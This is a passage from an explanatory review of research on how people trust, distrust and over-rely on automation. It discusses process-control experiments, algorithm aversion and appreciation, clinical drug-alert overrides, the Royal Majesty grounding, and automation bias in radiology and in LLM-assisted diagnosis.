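A small difference in initial trust can therefore become a large one. Imagine two operators who use a controller only while their trust in it is at least 6.5. One starts at 9.1 and the other, whose plant has been performing slightly worse, at 8.5. The same fault of size 3 lowers their trust to 6.9 and 6.3. The first operator leaves the controller on and sees it work properly on the next trial, which raises trust to 8.7. The second switches it off and so sees nothing that could raise trust above 6.3. After a few trials, the two have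 very different opinions of the same machine, both based on experience.

People did tend to use the rebuilt plant's controller always or never. Of the nine men, three ran the pump only by hand and three only automatically. The engineering students, running the pump with no errors, used the controller an average of 30% of the time, with a standard deviation of 48.3 percentage points, which are exactly the figures that result if three students out of ten always use it and seven never do. The loop would produce this pattern, but people may instead have settled on a method during training.

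Trust recovers more easily when people go on using the system. Jieun Lee put 56 drivers in a simulator with a car that controlled its own steering and speed. On the third of four drives, the automation handed back control with five seconds' notice, because of either fog or a malfunction. On the 100-point scale, average trust was 61.5 after this drive and 67.8 after the fault-free drive that followed. For 32 of the drivers, trust fell after the failure and then rose again. The experimenters had encouraged everyone to use the automation and nobody tried to turn it off, so all the drivers saw it working again. The drivers had also known in advance that they might have to take over, which probably reduced the loss of trust.

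Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly during automated drives, also in a simulator. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust dropped just after an error, then resumed growing as the car drove without further trouble.

The timing of errors also affects trust. Lee and See report that trust holds up better when a system starts out reliable and then deteriorates than when it starts out unreliable and then improves. The loop would help explain this, because people who give up on a system early will miss the improvement. It also supports Muir's advice to introduce new automation carefully.

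Some researchers have looked for a level of reliability below which trust collapses. Lee and See collected estimates of 90%, 70% and 60%, and concluded that no single figure holds for all systems. The sensible threshold depends on how accurate a person is without the aid and how serious a mistake would be. Drivers, for example, can tolerate more wrong traffic reports than brake failures.

### Does trust begin with predictability or with faith?

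Muir had predicted that trust would be based first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. To test this, she and Moray asked operators to rate all three, along with their overall trust, at different points in their experience with the plant. The results showed the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of overall trust early on, dependability later, and predictability last.

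Lee and See's explanation for the reversal was that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of what it did, so their early trust could be based on its purpose but not on its past performance. On this view, trust doesn't develop in a fixed order but depends on the information people have at the time. Couples usually learn about each other's behaviour first, whereas people often read a machine's instructions before they see it work.

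Neither order appeared in the replication by Jieun Lee and colleagues. Dependability was the best predictor of the men's trust at every point. After their first use of the automatic controller, it accounted for 90% of the variation in overall trust, against 45% for faith and 42% for predictability. Among the engineering students, dependability was the best predictor at three of the four points. At the end of training, the best predictor was faith, slightly ahead of predictability. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reported two experiments that also failed to support either order. These results are not independent, since they came from the same research group and the same rebuilt plant. FORRT's entry for *Trust in automation. Part II*, in an online atlas of replications, lists the men's study as a failed replication. That is fair for the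 order of the stages, but the effect of an unpredictable display did reappear.

Jieun Lee suggests that people have changed, because automation is far more familiar now than it was in the 1980s. She notes in support that the men left the pump on automatic 64% of the time, compared with 12% in Muir and Moray's experiment. But the engineering students, who came from the same university in the same period, did so only 27% of the time. When most people use a controller either all the time or never, one person can shift the average of a group of six by 17 percentage points, so these averages are weak evidence that people have changed. The studies differed in other ways too. Only the original operators could earn a bonus, and the replicators did not know all the original settings of the plant.

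Dependability may have been the best predictor of trust simply because of how the questions were worded. The dependability question was how far the operator could count on the pump to do its job, which is nearly the same as how far the operator trusted it. The faith question was about whether the pump would cope with other states of the system in the future, and the predictability question was about its behaviour from moment to moment. We would expect the closest paraphrase of "trust" to predict trust best, whatever people's trust was based on. This doesn't explain why faith was the best predictor in the original experiment, though that result might have been due to chance.

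With only six operators, chance can strongly affect the results. If a sample of six shows a correlation of 0.8 between faith and trust, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.98. With nine operators, a rating that accounts for 45% of the variation in trust in the sample could truly account for anywhere from almost none to 85% of it. The replicators had calculated that they needed ten people to detect the early link between faith and trust if it was as strong as in the original study, but after the crashes they had nine. The three ratings also overlapped heavily. At two of the four points, the men's ratings of predictability and dependability were so closely related that a regression could not reliably separate them.

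Small samples are less of a problem for the findings about errors than for the test of the stages. Each operator ran all nine pumps, so the researchers could compare a person's trust in a faulty pump with the same person's trust in a sound one, which largely cancelled out differences between people. The test of the stages had to compare people with each other, using one set of ratings per person at each point. Six or nine operators can therefore give reasonable evidence that an erratic display lowers trust, but they can't settle the order in which trust develops.

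## Why do people prefer their own judgement to a better aid?

The engineering students who ran the rebuilt milk plant usually trusted its pump but worked it by hand. Trust alone can't explain that choice, because an operator deciding whether to switch on a controller also has to consider how well he would do the job himself. John Lee and Neville Moray therefore measured self-confidence alongside trust. Later researchers asked a similar question about advice, namely why many users stick with their own forecasts when a program forecasts better than they do.

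### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Lee ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant for his 1992 dissertation, which Moray supervised. The plant had three automatic controllers, and operators could use each one or do its work by hand. They repeatedly rated their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence in manual control during the trials, while Lee recorded how much they used each controller. Lee and Moray reported in a 1994 article on this work that operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not.

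An operator who rates his trust in the automatic controller at 8 out of 10 and his self-confidence at 9 will tend to work by hand, because his self-confidence is higher. Another operator, with ratings of 5 and 3, will tend to use the controller even though he trusts it less than the first operator does. If the controller performs better than both of them, the first operator may have judged it correctly and only overestimated his own ability.

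Lee and Moray described these choices with a time-series model. Leaving out random error, it has the form

A(t) = φ A(t−1) + α [T(t) − S(t)] + B.

A(t) is the percentage of trial t that the operator spends in automatic control. T is trust, S is self-confidence, and B is that operator's standing bias for or against automation. The first term represents inertia, the tendency to keep doing what one did last time.

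Suppose that φ is 0.6, α is 4 and B is 20 (these values are invented). An operator whose trust exceeds his self-confidence by two points settles at using the automatic controller 70% of the time. A fault then lowers his trust to two points below his self-confidence. Over the next three trials his use of the controller falls to 54%, 44% and 39%, and it eventually settles at 30%. On the first of those trials he still uses the controller more than half the time, although he now trusts it less than himself. Inertia also delays his return to the controller after a repair.

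The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used each controller, and it also described their choices in another experiment with different faults. The individual biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. Trust and self-confidence don't account for all of the model's fit, because it also includes previous use. Any model that includes previous use will fit well if people repeat their earlier choices, as most operators of the rebuilt plant did by using its controller either always or never.

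Self-confidence can be justified, and an operator who outperforms an automatic controller should work by hand. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) ruled out this explanation by comparing people with automation that performed exactly as well as they did, and people still preferred to rely on themselves. They may have been overconfident or may have objected to machines, and an experiment can't separate the two without another person as an alternative to the machine.

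Victor Riley found a difference in the other direction. When he gave the same task to pilots and students, the pilots relied on the automation more. Pilots work with automation every day, so they may have had a stronger general bias towards it, which B represents. But pilots and students differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from Riley's comparison which difference mattered.

### Delegating to a machine or to a partner

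*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) reports two experiments in simulated process control in which people could hand tasks over to either automation or a supposed human partner. In the first experiment, trust was related to delegation in the same way for both, but less strongly for the human partner.

In the second experiment, whether people delegated to a partner also depended on how trustworthy they thought the partner would find them. This was not as important when they worked with automation. A worker may consider whether a colleague doubts his competence as well as how competent the colleague is, but an automatic controller has no opinion of him.

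Lewandowsky and colleagues attributed the difference between human and machine partners to ultimate responsibility. Two people who share a job can share the blame if it goes wrong, while someone who supervises a machine remains responsible for whatever it does and so has more reason to act on any distrust. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate responsibility, because people and machines differ in many other ways.

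### Expecting a perfect aid

In experiments with nearly 275 students, published in 2002, Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues studied aids that gave advice on a visual detection task. When asked for their opinions, the students favoured automated aids over human ones. In practice, though, they tended to rely on themselves, and they were more likely to reject an automated aid than a human one when it would have helped.

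Dzindolet and colleagues attributed this mismatch to a "perfect automation schema". People expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so they notice and remember its errors, whereas they expect another person to make some mistakes.

In three further studies in 2003, students judged whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the automated aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable aid. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this and increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust. Explanations that reduce disuse can therefore also lead people to misuse an unreliable aid.

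### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists have compared human forecasts with statistical ones since the 1950s, and the statistical ones have usually been more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies on predicting health and behaviour, in which algorithms did about 10% better than people on average. The paper defines an algorithm as any forecasting formula or rule based on evidence. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same or worse advice from a person.

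Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies. In three of them, with 361, 206 and 354 participants, people used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, with 410 and 1,036 participants, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. In the first four studies, participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. In the last study, they chose between the model's forecasts and another person's.

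Before they chose, some participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the right answers, some made forecasts and saw their own results, some saw both, and some saw neither. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the largest study, gives the exact number in each group who chose the model. The table lists these numbers beside the average errors participants expected.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Expected error of the model, in ranks | Expected error of their own forecasts, in ranks |
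|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 145 of 267 (54%) | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Their own results | 157 of 261 (60%) | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| The model's results | 111 of 253 (44%) | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) | 6.5 | 8.3 |

The model's actual error was about 4.3 ranks, and the participants' was about 8.3. All four groups expected the model to do better than they would, yet most of those who had seen it perform bet on themselves. These expectations are group averages, and some individuals no doubt thought they were better than the model. Still, across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so the model apparently had to seem clearly better before they would use it.

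In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who saw the model's results chose it less often. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better. Even these people chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although in the study with 410 participants this difference could have been due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the largest study partly because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

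Participants had some reason to lose confidence in the model. Those who had seen no results expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, which was more accurate. Participants also overestimated themselves, expecting about 17 exact answers and getting 2. Seeing their own results halved that estimate but did not make them significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

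Dzindolet's account of high expectations helps to explain why the model's errors surprised people, but not why they then turned to a forecaster they expected even less of. On average, every group thought the model more likely than themselves to get a forecast exactly right, so a belief that only a human could do so doesn't seem to explain the choice either. Even among the individuals who thought the model more likely to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

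### When people give algorithms more weight

Before seeing any errors, people often prefer algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. Within each experiment, all participants received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' answers.

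The measure in such studies is weight on advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 140 pounds, receives the advice "163" and changes the guess to 150. The guess has moved 10 of the 23 pounds toward the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 43%. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and 100% means adopting it.

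| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting whether one stranger would like another | 286 | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the results of the matchmaking experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give more weight to people.

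People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 24% and the algorithm's 34%, but the best weights are about 50% for one person and close to 100% for the algorithm.

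Participants could give the algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still miss more of its benefit. Suppose everyone's errors are independent, equally large on average, and as likely to be too high as too low. If you give another person's advice a weight of *w*, your expected squared error falls to (1−*w*)² + *w*² of what it was. A weight of 24% leaves 64% of the error, while the ideal weight leaves 50%. For an average of 314 people, the formula is (1−*w*)² + *w*²/314, so a weight of 34% leaves 44%, while the ideal weight leaves 0.3%. The true gain would be smaller because real crowds share some of their mistakes.

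Experts relied less on advice than other people did, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals in American national security with 301 members of the public on a weight estimate and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals discounted the advice heavily, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Three events are too few for a firm conclusion about accuracy, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that happened.

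Riley's pilots were also professionals, but they relied on automation more than students did. The two results may be compatible, because pilots have long experience of working with automation, whereas these forecasters were experts in the same judgement that the algorithm made.

### A little control over the forecast

A bet on a model is usually all or nothing, but people can follow advice partway. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether this freedom matters. They asked participants to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

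In the first study, which had 288 participants, 32% chose the model's forecasts over their own when they had to accept them unchanged. The share was 76% when people could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts. People given either option made smaller errors and earned more because they used the model more often. There is no sign that they were better forecasters than the rest.

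The second study, with 816 participants, varied how far people could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who could change nothing, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. On average, participants adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles changed them by 5.0, and those with a limit of 2 by 1.3.

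The small limit on adjustments seems worthwhile for an employer. If users can change each forecast by at most 2 percentiles, they can raise the model's average error by at most 2 percentiles. The employer gives up little accuracy, and many more people use the model.

These participants had read about the model's imperfection but had not yet experienced it. A third study, with 818 people, therefore included a round of forecasts and feedback. People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who had to accept them. They were also more likely to believe the model forecast better than they did, and to choose to use a model again.

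In *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated an earlier test of letting users control the forecast and only partly confirmed its findings. They also tested letting users control the process by choosing the model's input factors and the type of algorithm. Control over the forecast is a promising remedy, but designers shouldn't count on gains as large as in the first study.

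### What decides the direction

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 show that reactions vary widely. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 consumers and found a small average aversion to artificial intelligence, of 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a difference of this size means that a randomly chosen person judging a human will give a higher rating than one judging a machine about 56% of the time. Responses varied with the domain and the label researchers gave the system. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the resistance is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

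Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, propose that people prefer a machine to a human if they think the machine is more capable and see no need for personal treatment in the decision. If either condition fails, they prefer the human, by about half a standard deviation on average. A bank customer might therefore prefer a program for spotting fraudulent payments, but want a person to hear her reasons for missing a loan repayment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, this meta-analysis covered 163 studies and was meant to reconcile the 2015 findings on aversion with the 2019 findings on appreciation.

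Results also depend on whether a study measures attitudes or behaviour. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation in studies of attitudes. Dzindolet's student participants likewise spoke well of automated aids and then rejected them. A survey in which users praise a decision aid is therefore weak evidence that they will follow it.

*Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that most advice experiments like Logg's find either appreciation or no difference. Aversion may be rare in these experiments because participants often have no chance to see the algorithm err before they use its advice, and they always keep control of the final estimate. Dietvorst and colleagues found that both conditions make people more willing to use an algorithm.

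None of these averages directly measures whether people will use a better aid. Most of the comparisons are between a machine and another person, but the user of a decision aid is often choosing between the machine and his own judgement. An average preference for human doctors over diagnostic programs, for example, is little help in predicting whether a doctor will let a program overrule her.

### Telling the explanations apart

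Overconfidence, intolerance of machine error, responsibility, effort and a wish for control could each lead someone to reject a good aid. An experiment can separate them by changing one and holding the others constant.

Logg and colleagues tested whether overconfidence explains this preference. Before anyone had seen a forecast, they asked people to choose what would determine their bonus in the airline task. Among those choosing between the algorithm and another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm. Among those choosing between the algorithm and their own estimate, only 66% did. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), but people were more confident in themselves than in another participant. The drop of 22 percentage points therefore seems to come from how people saw themselves, though most still chose the algorithm over their own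 estimate.

Dietvorst and colleagues changed self-confidence in another way. They made success easier for some participants by paying them for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. These participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 3.20, compared with 2.67 under stricter rules. Their confidence in the model hardly differed, but fewer of them chose it. Like Lee and Moray's operators, they could choose not to use a machine without trusting it less.

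In one study, 354 participants chose between the model and a person from the first study, after seeing the results of one, both or neither. Seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it, and overconfidence can't explain this because the human forecaster was someone else. This is the only one of the five studies that tests algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the others let people choose their own forecasts over the model's.

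However, people's reactions to a model's mistakes and a stranger's differed less than the term "algorithm aversion" implies. Confidence in the model was 0.44 points lower among people who saw only its results than among people who saw nothing, and the corresponding difference for the human forecaster was 0.32 points. The human had made larger mistakes, so people were somewhat harsher on the model, but they were also less confident in the human after seeing the human's results. In the other studies, seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

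People judge machines more harshly partly because they believe machines will repeat their mistakes. Participants in the 2015 studies thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. The assumption is correct for a fixed formula, but a person who can learn is still the worse choice if he starts out much less accurate and has only a few forecasts in which to catch up.

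The wish for control is hard to separate from the wish to correct errors, since adjusting a forecast can satisfy both. The 2016 paper helps separate them because it varied how far people could adjust the model's forecasts. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little about an average error of 17.5, so people who mainly wanted to correct the model should have cared whether the limit was 2 or 10, but it hardly mattered to them. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people preferred to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the wish for control does not seem specific to machines. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a survey written for lawyers and policymakers, also includes agency and control among the causes.

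There is less evidence that responsibility explains the preference. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation about an operation more often than a computer's. They may have wanted someone to share the responsibility, or thought the doctor knew more. A better test would keep the adviser and its accuracy the same and change only who is held responsible for a bad result.

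*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) describes a case in which following a person instead of an automated aid was fatal. In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course, and their automatic systems told one pilot to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller told the pilot who should have climbed to descend. He obeyed the controller, the other pilot followed his automatic system, and both planes descended and collided. The case doesn't show why the pilot chose to follow the controller.

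Pearson and colleagues gave 126 students conflicting advice about the safest route for a military convoy. A map pointed to one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Students who saw the situation as riskier trusted the officer more, but trusted the map about the same. They might have wanted to share responsibility, but the experiment did not measure that. The officer also used information that was not on the map.

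Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Pearson and colleagues suggest that people under pressure may lack the capacity to work out whether an automated tool deserves their trust. Their evidence is weak. They measured workload instead of varying it, so the students may have found the task hard because they doubted the map. The answers on their workload scale also did not agree well with one another.

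Effort can't explain Dietvorst's findings, because participants entered their own forecasts whichever option they chose, so betting on the model didn't change their workload. Outside the laboratory, using an aid often does take work. Alex Kirlik wrote in the title of a 1993 paper, cited by Lee and See, that an aid "can (and should) go unused". For example, if an aid saves a clerk 20 seconds on a case but takes 30 seconds to set up, she loses 10 seconds each time she uses it, however much she trusts it.

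## Do people at work rely on automation too little or too much?

Most participants in these experiments used an unfamiliar program for an hour or two and risked no more than a small bonus. People at work may use the same system for years, sometimes because their employer requires it, and their mistakes can be fatal. Field studies and accident reports describe disuse and misuse, and Shoshana Zuboff found both in one industry.

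### The paper mills

For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Zuboff interviewed people whose jobs computers were changing, including workers at three paper mills, a bank and an insurance company. Pulp mill operators had judged the pulp by feel and smell, and few could have put what they knew into words. Then the mills moved the work to screens in a control room. Zuboff argued that operators now had to infer from numbers what they had once sensed directly. An operator who squeezes a handful of pulp can feel how wet it is. If he reads "12.4" instead, he has to know what the instrument measures, where it sits and which values are normal.

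Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* collects Zuboff's descriptions of the operators' reactions. At first they felt they could no longer see or touch their work, and they had "a blunt mistrust of the electronic data". They also doubted their own actions, because typing a command did not feel like doing anything. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of Zuboff's book, quotes one worker who compared the change to driving at night with the lights out while someone else pushes the accelerator. Some operators rejected the automatic controllers altogether.

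The operators' distrust was partly reasonable, since nobody can judge a reading without knowing what it refers to. One worker told Zuboff that you have to know what a number means before you can learn to trust the technology. Once operators had connected the numbers to the equipment, many began using them to look for trends and causes. This suggests that the problem was more in interpreting the data than in the data themselves, although we can't tell from interviews how often the controllers would have outperformed the operators.

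According to Lee and See, the mill workers in Zuboff's study first based their trust in the technology on trial and error, then on an understanding of how it worked, and finally on faith. Muir had predicted much the same order but found the reverse, perhaps because her operators, unlike the mill workers, had read a description of their plant before using it.

Some of the disuse had little to do with trust. Workers at one plant thought their wages should rise with their new responsibilities, and some protested by ignoring the data. Zuboff remarked that this was more elegant than breaking machines. A manager who saw only that the screens were unused could easily have mistaken the pay dispute for distrust of computers.

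Other mill workers relied on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, another review of the book, recounts that operators' attention at the most advanced mill lapsed so badly that they had to write out logs of their work, even though they knew the computer was already keeping the same records.

### Warnings that are usually wrong

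Operators sometimes ignore warnings and sometimes disable them. In January 1987, three linked locomotives ran past a stop signal near Baltimore into the path of a passenger train, and 16 people died. Someone had used tape to mute the warning whistle in the cab. This shows that someone found the whistle a nuisance, but it doesn't show how often the whistle had sounded unnecessarily.

Hospitals have much better records. Their prescribing software interrupts a doctor with a warning if, for example, two drugs may interact, and it logs whether the doctor overrides the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated that doctors and other clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction warnings. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. At the hospital in *An Evaluation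 of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings.

Override rates are not always this high. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* draws on 46,212 medication alerts from Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 22% of alerts in emergency departments and 29% in outpatient clinics. The alerts covered drug interactions as well as other problems, such as doses above the maximum.

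When doctors dismiss warnings, hospital researchers often blame "alert fatigue", in which people get so many irrelevant warnings that they stop paying attention to any of them. The evidence for this is weaker than the term's popularity suggests. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way and only three reported how often overrides were inappropriate. They also point out that doctors with alert fatigue should dismiss every kind of warning at similar rates, but in one study they discuss, the rates differed significantly by kind.

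Doctors can be very selective about which automated warnings they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about giving anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. When the patient had taken such a painkiller before, they overrode 60%. The figures imply that they overrode only 37 of the 949 warnings for other patients, or 4%. They presumably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again. Earlier tolerance is some evidence of safety, though not proof, and overriding a warning for that reason is different from dismissing it unread.

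A doctor who overrides an alert may not disagree with it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The reason they chose most often was that they would repeat the measurement. We can't tell from the log whether they chose it for sound medical reasons or because it was a convenient way to close the alert.

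People are sometimes right to ignore warnings. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that reminds doctors to verify a new patient's medicines. It appears if they open the form before the pharmacists have done their part. Another alert prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because of an old diagnosis such as depression, regardless of why the patient has been admitted this time.

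If a danger is rare, most of the warnings from even a well-built program can be false. Suppose a program flags 90% of dangerous prescriptions and 10% of safe ones, and a doctor needs 30 seconds to read a warning properly. The table shows the results for 10,000 prescriptions on two wards.

| | 1 prescription in 100 is dangerous | 1 prescription in 10 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 90 | 900 |
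| False warnings | 990 | 900 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 8% | 50% |
| Reading time per dangerous prescription found | 6 minutes | 1 minute |

On the ward where danger is rare, doctors are right to doubt any single warning, but they still have good reason to keep reading them, because catching a prescription that could kill someone is worth six minutes. If most of the "dangerous" prescriptions would cause nothing worse than a mild rash, the same six minutes may be a waste.

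Suppose two doctors each handle all 1,080 warnings on that ward. One reads every warning, judges each correctly and overrides the 990 false ones. The other overrides 990 at random and so dismisses about 82 of the 90 correct warnings. Both override 92% of the warnings, the same rate as at the hospital with 7,098 warnings. Counting mistakes as a share of overrides doesn't do much to distinguish the doctors, because only about 8% of the second doctor's overrides are mistakes. The useful measure is the share of correct warnings dismissed, which is zero for the first doctor and 92% for the second.

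Published figures don't settle the question. O'Sullivan and colleagues found estimates of inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies they reviewed looked at what happened to patients. False warnings could plausibly turn overriding into a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) suggests, so that doctors then miss the real ones. But a high override rate doesn't show that this happens.

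If the aid is at fault, the remedy is to fix it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted it more readily. If the new version kept all four important alerts, one alert in three would matter instead of one in twelve. But designers can't be sure of keeping them all, and Ray and colleagues warn that more selective alerts could cause dangerous omissions.

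### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around midday on 9 June 1995. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. Shortly after departure, the receiver lost its signal because the antenna had separated from its cable (Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn, 2003). The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, without accounting for sideways drift caused by current or wind. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 30 hours, until the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

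Spread over the voyage, that error is a drift of only about half a mile an hour on a ship making 14 knots, too slow for anyone on the bridge to have felt. The receiver signalled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in total, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver could also have triggered a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

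The officers could have checked the GPS against Loran-C, a radio navigation system with its own receiver on the bridge, which gave the correct position after the grounding. They treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and the second officer said he did not normally use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error of at least 15 miles a few hours later.

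On the last evening, the officers interpreted what they saw to fit what they expected from the GPS. The chief officer saw a radar target at about the time, bearing and distance he expected for the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it, but he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but he took no action on either report.

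The ship's master repeatedly visited or telephoned the bridge, and he looked at both the chart and the map on the radar display. But his officers had plotted the chart positions from GPS, and the map relied on the same receiver, so each check seemed to confirm the same wrong position. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* explains that a depth alarm would have sounded as the ship crossed the shoals, but the crew had left it set to zero metres.

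Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training by the cruise line, flaws in the bridge system's design, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had. Professional Mariner's article argues that this puts too much weight on automation and too little on basic seamanship. The two readings are compatible, since comparing one instrument with another is basic seamanship, and officers have little reason to do it when a receiver always seems to be right.

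### Missing the failures of a reliable system

Psychologists call poor monitoring of a system that usually works "complacency". In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people without flying experience do three tasks on a simple flight simulator. The participants kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system occasionally missed a fault, which the participant was supposed to notice and correct.

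When the system's reliability stayed the same, participants noticed only about a third of its failures. When it alternated between high and low, they noticed about four-fifths. In another experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures. The failures were therefore easy to see, and participants in the first experiment missed them because they had too little attention to spare.

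A favourable attitude to automation in general is a poor guide to who will fail to monitor it. Lee and See cite a study by the same three researchers that used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of failures and low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

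Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it against other evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

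Training doesn't seem to remove the bias either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT on six written cases, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Average scores were 85% with correct advice and 73% with flawed advice.

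This gap probably overstates the harm done by bad advice. A doctor who ignored all the bad advice would still tend to score lower than a colleague with good advice, because she had no help on those three cases. To measure how much bad advice misleads people, researchers also need a group that gets no advice.

### One account of both failures

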